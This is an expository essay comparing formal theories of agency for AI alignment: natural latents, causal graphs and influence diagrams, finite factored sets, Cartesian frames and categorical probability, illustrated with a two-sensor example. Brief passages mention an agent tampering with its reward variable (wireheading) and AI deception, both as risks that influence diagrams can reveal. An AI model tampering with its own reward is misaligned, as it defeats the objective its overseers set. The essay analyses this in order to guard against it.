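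Approximate natural latents are much better when each observable contains more data. Suppose Alice and Bob have six sensors, split into two groups of three, with each group treated as one observable. Seeing one group leaves only 0.0024 bits of uncertainty about Z, compared with 0.081 bits after seeing a single sensor. One roll of a biased die likewise gives little information about its bias, but 500 rolls give a good estimate. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating a thousand rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each. Their error bounds grow with the number of observables, so treating each roll as a separate observable would give a poor bound.

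Some data have no good natural latent. If both sensors were wrong 10% of the time, their readings would share only 0.32 bits of information. The total stochastic error would be 0.42 bits for Z, 0.68 bits for X's reading and 0.32 bits for the constant. The constant would do best, even though it explains none of the information the readings share.

Nobody can observe Z directly, so a researcher looking for it in data would need a substitute. A third sensor, also wrong 1% of the time, would do nearly as well. Given any one of the three readings, the other two share 0.041 bits. Adding this up over the three choices of reading gives a total error of 0.122 bits, compared with 0.119 for Z itself.

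### The translation guarantee

The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X and Y and use the latents Λ_A and Λ_B respectively. Each latent satisfies mediation in its owner's model, because a good model should explain why the observables are related. Alice wants to guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers. She can guarantee this, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

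A natural latent is enough because X and Y can share information only through Bob's latent. Alice's latent can be read from either X or Y alone, so it is information they share, and Bob's latent must contain it.

The argument also works when the conditions hold only approximately. Someone who knows Λ_B has H(Λ_A | Λ_B) bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Seeing X as well would remove part of it:

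H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ I(Λ_A; X | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X)

The second term is one of Alice's redundancy errors. The first is what X reveals about Alice's latent to someone who knows Bob's. Because Y nearly determines Alice's latent, X can't reveal much about that latent without also revealing something about Y:

I(Λ_A; X | Λ_B) ≤ I(X; Y | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | Y)

Combining the two lines gives the bound:

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ I(X; Y | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X) + H(Λ_A | Y)

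The uncertainty is at most Bob's mediation error plus Alice's two redundancy errors. The bound has no hidden constants, and if all the errors shrink to zero, the translation becomes exact. Wentworth and Lorell prove the result with diagrams of causal graphs. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates it in terms of entropies, which shortens the algebra, and credits the original with methods that work directly with causal structures.

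In the two-sensor example, suppose Alice's latent is the hidden bit and Bob's is the reading of X. Bob's mediation error is zero and Alice's redundancy errors are 0.081 bits each, so the bound is 0.162 bits, twice the actual uncertainty about the hidden bit given X. If Bob's latent is a constant, the bound rises to 1.02 bits, which is useless because the hidden bit has only 1 bit of entropy. With three sensors in each group, the bound for a perfect mediator falls below 0.005 bits.

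Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with more data. Carol has a coin and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch alone leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, almost all of it from coins that are close to fair. Given the coin's bias, the two batches are exactly independent, so by the theorem the bias must determine the majority to within about 0.12 bits. This bound counts the larger redundancy error twice. The other redundancy error is zero, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly, so the bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits.

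The theorem also shows that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use the reading of X as his latent, since it is always a perfect mediator, so Alice's latent must be a function of X. Bob could also use Y, so Alice's latent must be a function of Y too. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

Alice is therefore protecting herself against the worst choice Bob could make, much as Kosoy's agents protect themselves against the least favourable distribution. If she knew more about how Bob builds his models, a weaker condition might be enough. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that their conditions are the most general ones "absent further constraints". If Bob did use the raw data as his latent, Alice would learn little from the guarantee, because she already knew that her concept could be worked out from the data.

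The guarantee also does not provide a way to find the translation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two people who want to talk would still have to discover which words refer to which natural latents. They expect many different minds to use natural latents, because a system that can pass only limited information from one place to another will tend to keep the smallest mediator. This argument is informal, whereas the theorem is about what can be translated if both agents already have their latents. Eisenstat's condensation is another attempt to explain why different minds might share concepts.

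### What the agents have to agree on

A human and an AI system may make different predictions. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* objected that an AI system could learn from data that humans can't learn much from. A reply explained that the two agents need to agree only about the parts of the world represented by X and Y. They may have learned from different sources and disagree about everything else. Another comment pointed out that the guarantee then covers only latents that make X and Y independent, and compared this limitation to familiar problems with deception and with wireheading, in which an AI system tampers with its own reward signal.

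The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts and agree on the probabilities of those parts. A lemma in Wentworth and Lorell's appendix allows the second assumption to be relaxed. Suppose Alice thinks that Y is wrong 1% of the time and Bob thinks it is wrong 2% of the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is then about 0.0027 bits from Alice's distribution to Bob's. If Bob's latent is a perfect mediator in his own model, its mediation error under Alice's probabilities is at most this amount, so a small disagreement about predictions makes the translation only slightly worse.

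A more basic objection is that real agents may not have Bayesian beliefs. The essay describes a case in which Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob is a large neural network whose predictions match hers. The network need not contain anything that looks like a probability calculation. If a researcher finds activations (the numbers the network computes internally) that mediate between the first hundred rolls and the next hundred, those activations must approximately encode the die's bias, though they may encode other things as well. If the researcher can also estimate them from either set of a hundred rolls alone, they encode the bias and almost nothing else about the rolls.

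This reply works for any system that makes definite probabilistic predictions, however it computes them, but an infra-Bayesian agent does not make such predictions. If Bob has the earlier credal set, in which Y's error rate is anything from 0 to 20%, the information the sensors share lies between 0.27 and 0.92 bits. Alice has no single distribution to agree with, so the theorem doesn't apply as it stands. Extending it to such an agent would first require defining mediation and redundancy for a set of distributions.

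Wentworth generally sees ideal agents as a limiting case that real agents approach, humans more closely than bacteria. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that when real agents don't fit the mathematics, that is a strong hint that the mathematics is wrong, and gave financial markets as an example. Some theorems suggest that a system nobody can extract free money from must behave as if it maximized the expected value of a single utility function. But even an ideal market, which nobody can exploit, may trade Apple shares for Google shares at different rates depending on how its traders came to hold their shares. The theorems had assumed that preferences don't depend on history, and Wentworth concluded that researchers should revise the theorems.

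### Concepts without goals

The definitions of mediation and redundancy do not involve actions or rewards. The agent in the two-sensor example earns 0.9802 by copying X, whether or not it has any concept of the hidden bit. A theory of agents presumably needs to include what they want and how they decide, and infra-Bayesianism starts from these questions.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that human goals depend on human concepts. People cared about their friends and trees long before anyone knew about quantum fields. The things they value are latent variables in their models of the world, so an AI system can't learn or pursue human values unless it can represent those variables. The essay calls this the pointers problem. On this view, we need a theory of concepts before a theory of how to make an AI system pursue the right goals, because nobody can specify a goal in terms of a concept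 the system doesn't have.

Wentworth also told AXRP that agency, goals and world models have to be worked out more or less together, and compared them to force, mass and acceleration in Newton's physics. Newton could be confident that he had the right concepts only when a simple law related them. No comparable law yet connects natural latents to goals, so by this standard they are at an early stage. The essay describes them as a low-level tool and says that everyday concepts such as cars and trees will probably need more complicated structures, built from several latents at once.

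Because the theory has no rewards, a small error bound also doesn't guarantee that mistakes will do little harm. Entropy depends on how likely a mistake is, but not on how harmful it is. Suppose an AI system uses the reading of X in place of a person's concept of the hidden bit. The two differ 1% of the time, and the translation error is 0.081 bits. If the person gains 1 when the system gets the bit right and loses 1 when it gets it wrong, the system earns 0.98 on average, compared with 1 if it always knew the bit. If the person instead loses 1,000 for each mistake, the system loses about 9 per decision on average, although the translation error is still 0.081 bits.

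## The case for causal structure: graphs, influence diagrams and factored sets

Causal models can include decisions and rewards, which natural latents leave out, and they also predict what happens when somebody changes a system. Such predictions matter for safety because an AI system may face conditions that were absent from its training data, such as a broken sensor or a new way to act.

Researchers use three formalisms to describe causal structure. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the theory of causal graphs. Influence diagrams add an agent's decisions and rewards to such a graph. Finite factored sets, which Scott Garrabrant invented, have neither arrows nor a fixed list of variables.

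### What a causal graph asserts

A causal graph makes a claim about probabilities and a claim about interventions. The claim about probabilities, called the Markov condition, is that each variable depends directly only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. In the two-sensor example, Z is the only parent of X and of Y, so

P(z, x, y) = P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | z)

The claim about interventions is that forcing a variable to a value removes the arrows into it and leaves the rest of the system alone. If a technician forces X to read 1, the term P(x | z) drops out of the formula and the other two terms stay the same, so Y still reads 1 only half the time.

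*d-separation* is a rule for reading conditional independence off a graph. We trace every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether the known variables block it. A path is open unless one of these conditions holds:

- It passes through a known variable in a chain (→ Z →) or a fork (← Z →).
- It passes through a *collider*, a variable with two arrows pointing into it (→ C ←), and neither C nor anything downstream of C is known.

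Two variables are d-separated if no path between them is open. The only path between the sensors is the fork at Z, so they are d-separated given Z. Suppose we add a variable A for whether the sensors agree, with arrows from X and Y. A is a collider, so learning A as well as Z opens a new path. The sensors should now be dependent, because once we know whether they agree, X determines Y.

Two d-separated variables are independent in every distribution that satisfies the Markov condition, and variables that are not d-separated are dependent in nearly all such distributions. The exceptions are coincidences, such as if X misreported exactly half the time, which would make it independent of Z despite the arrow. People who infer graphs from data usually assume *faithfulness*, meaning that no independence in the data is such a coincidence.

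### Adding decisions and rewards

An influence diagram of the two-sensor example has a node D for the agent's guess and a node U for its reward:

```
      Z
    ↙   ↘
   X     Y
   ↓     ↓
   D  →  U
```

The arrow from X to D means that the agent sees X before it guesses. The reward depends on the guess and on Y.

In 2021, Everitt, Carey and colleagues gave a test for whether an agent could benefit from observing a variable. It applies to diagrams with one decision and to variables the decision doesn't influence. Some choice of probabilities and rewards makes the observation useful exactly when the variable is not d-separated from the rewards the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent sees.

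| Agent already sees | New observation | Could it help? | Gain in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | X | Yes | 0.4802 |
| X | Z | Yes | 0.0098 |
| X | A third sensor, wrong 1% of the time | Yes | 0 |
| Z | X | No | 0 |

The third sensor doesn't help with these numbers. When it disagrees with X, either guess is right half the time, so the agent may as well keep copying X. If the third sensor were wrong only 0.1% of the time, the agent would gain 0.0088 by copying it instead. The test can therefore rule out a reason to look at a sensor whatever the numbers are, but otherwise it can only show that the agent might have one.

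Similarly, an agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to its reward. In the diagram above, no arrow leads from D to Y. If the agent could tamper with Y, we would have to add one, and the agent could then earn 1 every time by making Y match its guess. An engineer could notice this risk before training if the diagram includes that arrow.

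### What robust agents have to learn

So far the researcher has drawn the graph, and the agent may know nothing about it. An agent that copies X earns 0.9802 whether the true graph is the fork X ← Z → Y or the chain X → Z → Y, so it can do well in one environment without knowing which graph is correct.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent needs a causal model of its environment to do well in many altered versions of it. The alterations are interventions on variables, including random mixtures of interventions, and the agent learns which one applies before it chooses a policy. If the agent has no regret under any of them, its policies determine the causal graph and probabilities for all the variables that affect the reward. This holds for almost all influence diagrams in which the decision doesn't influence the environment. If the regret is small but not zero, the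 policies determine an approximate model.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a technician forces Y to read 0 with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. An agent that sees X read 1 should guess 1 as long as (1 − q) · 0.9802 is more than 0.5. It therefore switches to guessing 0 when q reaches about 0.49, and a researcher who found this point could calculate the 0.9802 from it. The researcher could also learn which way the arrow points if the technician forced X to read 1 as well. In the chain, the agent would still switch at about 0.49, but in the fork, Y would be 1 only half the time even if the technician left Y alone, so any positive q would make 0 the better guess.

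The theorem shows that someone could work out a causal model from the agent's policies, but it doesn't show where the agent stores the model or whether anyone could find it by looking inside the agent. It also assumes low regret under a very large family of interventions, and an agent that has low regret under only a few of them may know much less.

In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved a related result for agents whose actions do change their environment. They showed how to use the choices of an agent that can achieve goals with many steps to estimate the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The estimates are more accurate for agents that can handle longer goals, but an agent that only looks one step ahead doesn't need a model of these probabilities. The probabilities predict the effects of actions, but they don't by themselves show which parts of a state influence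 which others.

### Worlds without given variables

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) objects that Pearl's method needs somebody to divide the world into variables before it can infer causes from statistics. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may reason correctly about the wrong variables. Garrabrant would rather start with a set of possible worlds and consider every variable that anyone could define on it.

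In this approach, a variable is a partition of the worlds. The question "What does X read?" divides the eight worlds of the two-sensor example into two groups of four. There are 4,140 partitions of eight worlds, and many of them determine others. Pearl's basic methods of inference can't handle variables related in this way unless the researcher also has experimental data.

Suppose that a second screen, X′, always displays the same reading as X. Once we know either reading, we learn nothing more about Z from the other. A faithful graph must therefore d-separate Z from X given X′, and from X′ given X. This rules out an arrow between Z and either screen, but without one the Markov condition implies that Z is independent of both, which is false. No graph on these three variables satisfies both faithfulness and the Markov condition, and the same is generally true when some variables determine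 others.

In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant traces the disagreement to "variable non-realism", the view that there is "nothing real about the variables beyond their information content". On this view, if X and X′ always match, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third variable responds to. A defender of graphs could reply that the screens are separate objects and that a technician could alter one without the other. In that case there are possible worlds where X and X′ differ, and Garrabrant's method would treat them as different variables once the set included those worlds.

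The objection matters for agents because their plans contain simplified copies of the world. When a chess player forecasts the result of a move, the forecast influences the move and the move influences the result. An accurate forecast is also a less detailed version of the result, so we might draw an arrow from the result to the forecast. That would create a loop, which causal graphs forbid. Garrabrant hoped to remove such loops by combining a theory of time with a theory of abstraction. His previous formalism, Cartesian frames, had mostly failed to capture time.

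### Factors, histories and time

A *factorization* of a set of worlds is a set of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one world. Each factor must have more than one part. A *finite factored set* is a finite set of worlds together with a factorization. In the two-sensor example, the factors can be the hidden bit Z and two error bits, N1 and N2, which record whether X and Y misreport. Each of the three factors has two values, which gives the eight worlds.

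The variables Z, X and Y would also pick out each world exactly once. They are a poor choice of factors because Garrabrant requires factors to be independent when assigning probabilities. A factor therefore represents an independent source of randomness, whereas a node in a causal graph may depend on other nodes.

The *factor history* of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines it:

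| Partition | Factor history |
|---|---|
| The hidden bit Z | Z |
| The reading of X | Z, N1 |
| The reading of Y | Z, N2 |
| Whether X differs from Y | N1, N2 |
| Both readings together | Z, N1, N2 |

Two partitions are *orthogonal* if their factor histories have no factor in common. The hidden bit is orthogonal to whether the sensors differ, but X and Y are not orthogonal, because both depend on Z. One partition is *before* another if its factor history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the other's also includes additional factors. Z is strictly before X and Y, and neither sensor is before the other. This notion of time depends only on which factors must be settled to determine the value of each partition.

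A less detailed version of a variable can never come after the variable, since whatever determines the details also determines the summary. This can remove the chess player's loop. The forecast might depend on one factor, the move on that factor and a second, and the result on those two and a third. The forecast then comes before the move, and the move before the result, even if the forecast can be inferred from the result.

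To test *conditional orthogonality* given a variable Z, we keep only the worlds in which Z has a particular value and work out the factor histories again. Two partitions are orthogonal given Z if their new histories are disjoint for every value of Z. When Z is 0, N1 alone determines X and N2 alone determines Y, so the sensors are orthogonal given Z.

The new histories must also meet another requirement. If we combine the history's factors from any remaining world with all the other factors from any other remaining world, the result must be one of the remaining worlds too. If we know that X reads 0, then either Z is 0 and the sensor is right, or Z is 1 and the sensor is wrong, so we can no longer vary Z and N1 separately. Each now has both factors in its history, so Z and N1, which were orthogonal before we knew X, are no longer orthogonal given X. In the same way, conditioning on a collider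 d-connects its causes.

### Why the theorem covers every product distribution

By the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets, X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if they are conditionally independent given Z in every *product distribution*, meaning a probability distribution in which the factors are independent.

The word "every" is essential because variables that are not orthogonal can still be independent under some distributions. In the two-sensor example, the reading of X and whether X differs from Y both depend on N1, so they are not orthogonal. They are still independent when Z is a fair coin, because X then reads 1 with probability 0.5 whether or not the sensors differ. If Z is 1 with probability 0.6, X reads 1 with probability 0.598 overall, but with probability 0.5 when the sensors differ.

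Let p, a and b be the probabilities that Z, N1 and N2 are 1. The probability that X reads 1 and the sensors differ, minus the product of the two separate probabilities, is

a(1 − a)(1 − 2b)(1 − 2p)

The variables are independent exactly when this is zero. That happens if Z is fair, if Y is wrong half the time, or if X is always right or always wrong. For all other values they are dependent.

Garrabrant's proof uses polynomials of this kind. If two partitions are orthogonal, the terms of the corresponding polynomial cancel, so it is zero everywhere. Conversely, a polynomial that is zero for every choice of probabilities must be the zero polynomial, and Garrabrant uses the unique factorization of polynomials to show that the histories must then be disjoint.

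### Inferring time from data

The theorem lets a researcher use statistical independence as evidence of orthogonality, and then infer which variables come first. Suppose Z is 1 with probability 0.6 and a researcher has data on Z and X. Z is independent of N1, which records whether X differs from Z. If that is no coincidence, Z and N1 have disjoint factor histories, and two facts follow:

- X and N1 together determine Z, so every factor in Z's history is in X's history or N1's. None is in N1's, so they are all in X's.
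- Z and X together determine N1, so by the same argument X's history contains N1's. N1 is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor, which is missing from Z's.

Z is therefore strictly before X. Pearl's method can't establish this from probabilities alone, because the fork and the chain allow the same distributions. The factored set can, because it treats "X differs from Z" as a variable like any other. The argument depends on the sensor's error rate being the same for both values of Z. If X were wrong 1% of the time when Z is 0 and 2% when Z is 1, its errors would not be independent of Z, and the argument would not apply.

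In the original example the coin is fair, so X is also independent of N1. The same argument then also puts X strictly before Z, which is a contradiction. Garrabrant acknowledges that fair coins and other probabilities that are simple fractions cause this problem, and said on AXRP that Pearl's framework has it too. Both frameworks treat such probabilities as coincidences, although a person who sees no reason to favour either of two outcomes will often assign each a probability of exactly one half.

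One possible remedy is to add symmetries to a factored set, such as a rule that swapping two factors changes nothing. Garrabrant didn't know whether inference would still work. The problem is awkward for one of his intended applications, finding causal order among the probabilities that a reasoner gives to mathematical statements, because equal probabilities are likely to be common there. In *Finite Factored Sets*, a talk on the theory, Garrabrant had rated the theory "about as exciting as Logical Induction", an earlier method for assigning such probabilities.

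The same argument can also pick out good concepts. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. A third concept, "grue", adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, covers green 0s and blue 1s. Number and colour each come before grue, so they are more basic, even though number and grue together also describe the symbol completely. Garrabrant suggests that the individual neurons of a neural network may be like grue, and that people may be misreading the network by treating them as its basic parts. The test identifies concepts from which others are built, while Wentworth and Lorell look for concepts that two observers would share. It is a proof of concept, and nobody could apply it directly to a large network.

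### Decisions and interventions without arrows

Factored sets can also describe what an agent observes. In the two-sensor example, we can represent the agent's policy by adding one factor for its guess if X reads 0 and another for its guess if X reads 1, which brings the number of worlds to 32. By Garrabrant's definition, the agent observes X if its policy is orthogonal to X and each part of the policy affects the reward only when X has the matching reading. Both conditions hold here, so the agent can treat the reading as settled when it chooses a guess.

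They fail in some decision theory puzzles. In *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor flips a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for money. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent only if the agent would have handed over the money on tails. An agent that sees tails has not observed the coin by this definition, because its choice also affects what happens on heads.

Interventions are harder to express in a factored set than in a causal graph. A causal graph gives "force X to read 1" a definite meaning for any variable in the graph. In the factored set, we can change X by changing either the hidden bit or the sensor's error. Changing the hidden bit also changes Y, but changing the error doesn't. Garrabrant calls a partition *counterfactable* if it contains exactly as much information as the factors in its history. X is not counterfactable, because we can't tell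 from its reading which of Z and N1 produced it. He thinks this explains why some counterfactual questions seem to have no clear answer. Someone who wants to predict the effect of a technician's repair may still prefer the graph.

Graphs are also easier to read than factored sets. Ten binary variables fit in one drawing, but they define 1,024 worlds and an enormous number of partitions. When Daniel Filan asked on AXRP why the theory had so few pictures, Garrabrant replied that a drawing of a factored set would be a collection of unconnected dots.

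### From graphs to factored spaces

In 2024, Garrabrant and colleagues presented *factored space models* as an alternative to causal graphs. Every variable in these models is a function of independent sources of variation. A summary of a variable is another function of the same sources, so the exact state of a gas and its temperature can both appear in one model. In a causal graph, the node for the temperature would be a deterministic function of the node for the exact state, and this causes the same trouble as the second screen.

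Two variables are *structurally independent* when the way they depend on the sources guarantees their independence. The central theorem is that variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent in every distribution that factorizes over the space. The theorem also covers conditional independence, and it generalizes the result that d-separation identifies the independencies common to all distributions on a graph.

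The graph's arrow from Z to X allows the sensor to have a different error rate for each value of Z, so one error bit is not enough. We can instead use two binary sources, one for the value X would take if Z were 0 and one for the value it would take if Z were 1. With two similar sources for Y and one for Z, the five sources can produce every distribution that the graph allows. X and Y both depend on Z, but once Z is known they depend on different sources, so they are structurally independent given Z, which agrees with d-separation. The method for inferring time no longer puts Z before X, because whether X differs from Z now depends on Z as well as on the sensor's two sources.

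### Infinite sets and the search for a factorization

Garrabrant's original theorem covers only finite sets, while physical quantities such as position and time are usually modelled as continuous. The theorem does not extend straightforwardly to infinite sets. For example, infinite sequences of bits can be factored with one factor for each bit. The questions "Are all the bits 0?" and "Are all the bits 1?" are then independent in every product distribution, because when the bits are independent, at least one of these events must have probability zero. But both questions depend on every bit, so it would be odd to call them orthogonal.

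A variable may also have no factor history when there are infinitely many factors. Suppose each factor is one bit of an infinite sequence, and the variable is whether the sequence contains finitely many 1s. The bits after any given point are enough to determine the answer, but no bit comes after every point, so there is no smallest set of factors that determines it.

Later work has removed much of this restriction. Matthias Mayer's *The Fundamental Theorem for measurable factor spaces* extends the fundamental theorem to general measurable spaces, the setting for most of modern probability theory. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) starts from a family of independent random quantities on any probability space and characterizes all the conditional independencies that follow from their independence. It considers only distributions that give probability zero to every event that has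 probability zero under the original distribution. This deals with the puzzle about endless sequences. If the original bits are fair coin flips, "all 0s" and "all 1s" both have probability zero in every distribution considered, so the answer to each question is certain, which makes the two questions trivially independent.

These results take the independent sources as given, but someone who starts from raw data has to find them. A set of eight worlds has 1,681 factorizations, and a set of sixteen has about 182 billion. A set of seven has only one, which has a single factor, because seven is prime. Garrabrant therefore allows models with more worlds than anyone can distinguish by observation, so there is no limit on the size of the models to search. He left open whether any algorithm could always decide if one variable must come before another, given a list of which variables are orthogonal.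 A bound on the size of the models worth checking would be enough to make such an algorithm possible, but it might still be far too slow.

The search also needs a great deal of data. Garrabrant told AXRP that, as in Pearl's framework, inferring time makes most sense when researchers can repeat a trial a huge number of times. He expected the applications to agents to depend less on such data, because researchers would use a factored set to describe a situation without having to infer it from statistics.

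## The case for frames and category theory as a common language

Credal sets, entropies, graphs and partitions are different kinds of mathematical object, which makes it hard to compare the theories built on them. Category theorists describe an object only by its maps to and from other objects, whatever it is made of. If the maps in two formalisms fit together in the same way, a proof that uses only maps should apply to both, and researchers could compare the formalisms without adopting either. The University of Oxford's *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI*, the page of a two-year project that began in October 2024, says this approach is powerful because it can organize statistical models and the ways they combine.

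### Categories, morphisms and functors

A *category* consists of objects and maps between them, called *morphisms*. A morphism from A to B and a morphism from B to C compose into a morphism from A to C. Grouping a longer chain differently doesn't change the result, and every object has an identity morphism, which leaves any morphism it is composed with unchanged.

In one standard category, the objects are finite sets and the morphisms are tables of probabilities. Sensor X is a morphism from the values of the hidden bit to the sensor's readings. It sends each value to the matching reading with probability 0.99 and to the other with probability 0.01. An observer who infers the hidden bit from X uses a morphism in the opposite direction, with the same probabilities because the bit is fair. Composing this inference with sensor Y gives a morphism from X's readings to Y's that sends each reading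 to the matching one with probability 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802.

A *functor* translates one category into another. It sends objects to objects and morphisms to morphisms, and it preserves identities and composition. For example, we can replace each table of probabilities with a list of which outputs are possible for each input. This preserves composition, because an output is possible after two steps exactly when some intermediate value makes it possible. But a sensor that is wrong 1% of the time and one that is wrong 20% of the time then become the same morphism. So a functor between two formalisms doesn't show that they are equivalent.

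### An agent as a table

Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, objects that models such as AIXI make the division between agent and environment a basic feature of the world. In his theory, this division is only one of many ways to divide the world. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world a · e to each pair (a, e). The frame describes what the agent could do, but not what it wants or will choose.

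In the two-sensor example, the agent's options are its four policies, and the environment's options are the four pairs of readings. Each world records both readings and the guess. The table shows the guess and whether it is right.

| Policy | X = 0, Y = 0 | X = 0, Y = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 0, right | 0, wrong | 0, right | 0, wrong |
| Always guess 1 | 1, wrong | 1, right | 1, wrong | 1, right |
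| Copy X | 0, right | 0, wrong | 1, wrong | 1, right |
| Reverse X | 1, wrong | 1, right | 0, right | 0, wrong |

Every policy is right in exactly two columns, and no two policies are right in the same two. So no row dominates another, meaning that no row does at least as well as another in every column and better in at least one. The maximin rule can't rank the policies either, because each earns 0 in its worst column. Copying X is best because the two columns in which the sensors agree have a total probability of 0.9802, but the frame does not contain this probability.

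*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) leaves adding probabilities to future work. Without them, the theory can't express the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility.

### Control and observation

An agent can *ensure* a property of the world if the property holds in every column of some row, and *prevent* it if the property holds in no column of some row. It *controls* a property if it can do both. In the example, the agent controls whether its guess is 0 and whether its guess matches X. It doesn't control whether its guess is right, because no policy is right in every column or wrong in every column. Most models would treat the guess as the agent's output, but in a frame, "guess 0 or guess 1" is no more basic than "match X or don't".

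An agent *observes* a property if it can make its choice depend on that property. More precisely, for any two options a and b, it must have an option that gives the same world as a whenever the property holds and the same world as b whenever it doesn't. Our agent observes whether X reads 0. For instance, if we combine "always guess 0" when X reads 0 with "always guess 1" otherwise, we get "copy X", which is in the table. The same combination for Y would be right in every column, and no row is, so the agent does not observe Y.

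Garrabrant proves that an agent can't both control and observe the same property, provided that the environment has at least one option. Suppose that in some column, option a leads to a world with the property and option b to a world without it. To observe the property, the agent needs an option that matches b if the property holds and a if it doesn't. In this column, such an option is impossible:

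- If it led to a world with the property, it would have to match b, which leads to a world without it.
- If it led to a world without the property, it would have to match a, which leads to a world with it.

An observed property must therefore be the same within each column, while a controlled property varies within every column. Garrabrant sees a hint of time in this result, since the facts an agent observes must come before the facts it controls.

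The definitions also have some odd consequences. A bystander with only one option observes everything, because it has no choices to vary. In another of Garrabrant's examples, an agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella, but a meteor might strike before the agent is born. The agent no longer controls whether it carries an umbrella, because it can't ensure this if the meteor strikes. Yet it counts as observing whether the meteor strikes, although it never exists in the world where that happens. Garrabrant accepts such results because "observing" a fact here means having choices that can depend on it, and doesn't require looking at anything.

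### Comparing and combining agents

A morphism from frame C to frame D lets C's agent play D's game. It consists of a function g from the options of C's agent to those of D's agent, and a function h from the options of D's environment back to those of C's environment. For every option a of C's agent and every option f of D's environment, the results must agree:

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

Here · gives the worlds in C and ⋆ gives those in D. Suppose another agent can't see X, so it has only the rows "always guess 0" and "always guess 1". A morphism from its frame to the original matches each row and column with itself. No morphism goes the other way, because no row in the smaller table has the same effect as copying X.

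This comparison depends on how much detail the worlds contain. If they record only whether the guess was right, a morphism from the larger frame to the smaller one does exist. It matches every column of the smaller table with a column of the larger one where X is 0, so that copying X is the same as always guessing 0. A morphism can therefore reflect either an agent with more options or an environment with fewer, which are different kinds of advantage.

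Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if they match, up to relabelling, once we delete duplicate rows and columns. For example, we could have given the environment eight options, one for each combination of the hidden bit and the two sensor errors. Each pair of readings would then have two identical columns, because the worlds don't record the hidden bit. Deleting the duplicates would give the table above.

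Describing worlds in less detail can create more duplicates. If the worlds record only whether the guess was right, X's reading makes no difference for the agent that can't see X, and the table shrinks to two columns. Simplifying the worlds in this way is a functor, because every morphism between the detailed frames is still a morphism between the simpler ones.

Three operations combine frames:

- The *sum* describes an agent that can choose which of two games to play. If our agent could also decline to guess, its frame would be the sum of the table above and a frame with one row and one column.
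- In the *product*, the environment chooses the game, so the agent needs a plan for both. The table above is itself the product of a game in which X reads 0 and a game in which X reads 1.
- The *tensor* describes two agents that work as a team.

Frames can also describe an agent that is part of another, such as a sales department within a company. Garrabrant and his co-authors distinguish two cases. An *additive* subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options, like a person who has made a commitment. A *multiplicative* subagent is like a member of a team, whose environment includes the other members. Suppose Alice decides what to guess when X reads 0 and Bob decides what to guess when X reads 1. Together they have four policies, but Alice has only two options, and Bob's choice is part of her environment.

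Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can split any subagent relation into two steps: the larger agent commits to a subset of its options, and the subagent is then a member of the resulting team. They would like to know which members most need to stay aligned for the team to act well, but they have no theorem about this.

### A new reading of Chu spaces

Mathematicians had already studied these tables as *Chu spaces*, and the ways of combining them correspond closely to operations in linear logic. Garrabrant gives them a new name because reading them as descriptions of agents raises different mathematical questions. In a comment on Garrabrant's later talk, Ramana Kumar said he had formalized Cartesian frames in the proof assistant HOL.

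Garrabrant summarized the project as reasoning like Pearl's, applied to objects like those of game theory, with a motivation like Hutter's. Pearl infers causal graphs from probabilities, and Garrabrant similarly wanted to infer control, observation and time from the table alone. He hoped that a fair number of alignment researchers would use frames as readily as the standard model of an agent that exchanges actions and observations with its environment. Ben Pace reviewed the essay and rated it very highly, mainly for its philosophical perspective, but he hadn't understood the idea the first few times he read the mathematics.

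Garrabrant had already moved on to factored sets by September 2021, when he announced a version of the theory of frames that Herrmann and Lopez-Wild had rewritten for philosophers (Garrabrant 2021). He said on the AXRP podcast that the central function in a frame "was itself derived, but not treated that way". This function maps each pair of options, one for the agent and one for the environment, to a world. Like any function, it is a relation that meets certain conditions. The set of pairs also has a special structure, because we can change the agent's option without changing the environment's. Garrabrant looked for the conditions that give a set this structure, which led him to orthogonality, the central idea of factored sets.

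The formalisms are closely related. We can build a factored set with two factors, the agent's policy and the pair of readings. Its 16 elements correspond to the 16 cells of the table, and a function maps each element to one of the eight possible combinations of readings and guess. Together, the factored set and the function contain the same information as the frame, except that they do not record which factor belongs to the agent. If we split the policy into Alice's choice and Bob's choice, we get a factored set with three factors.

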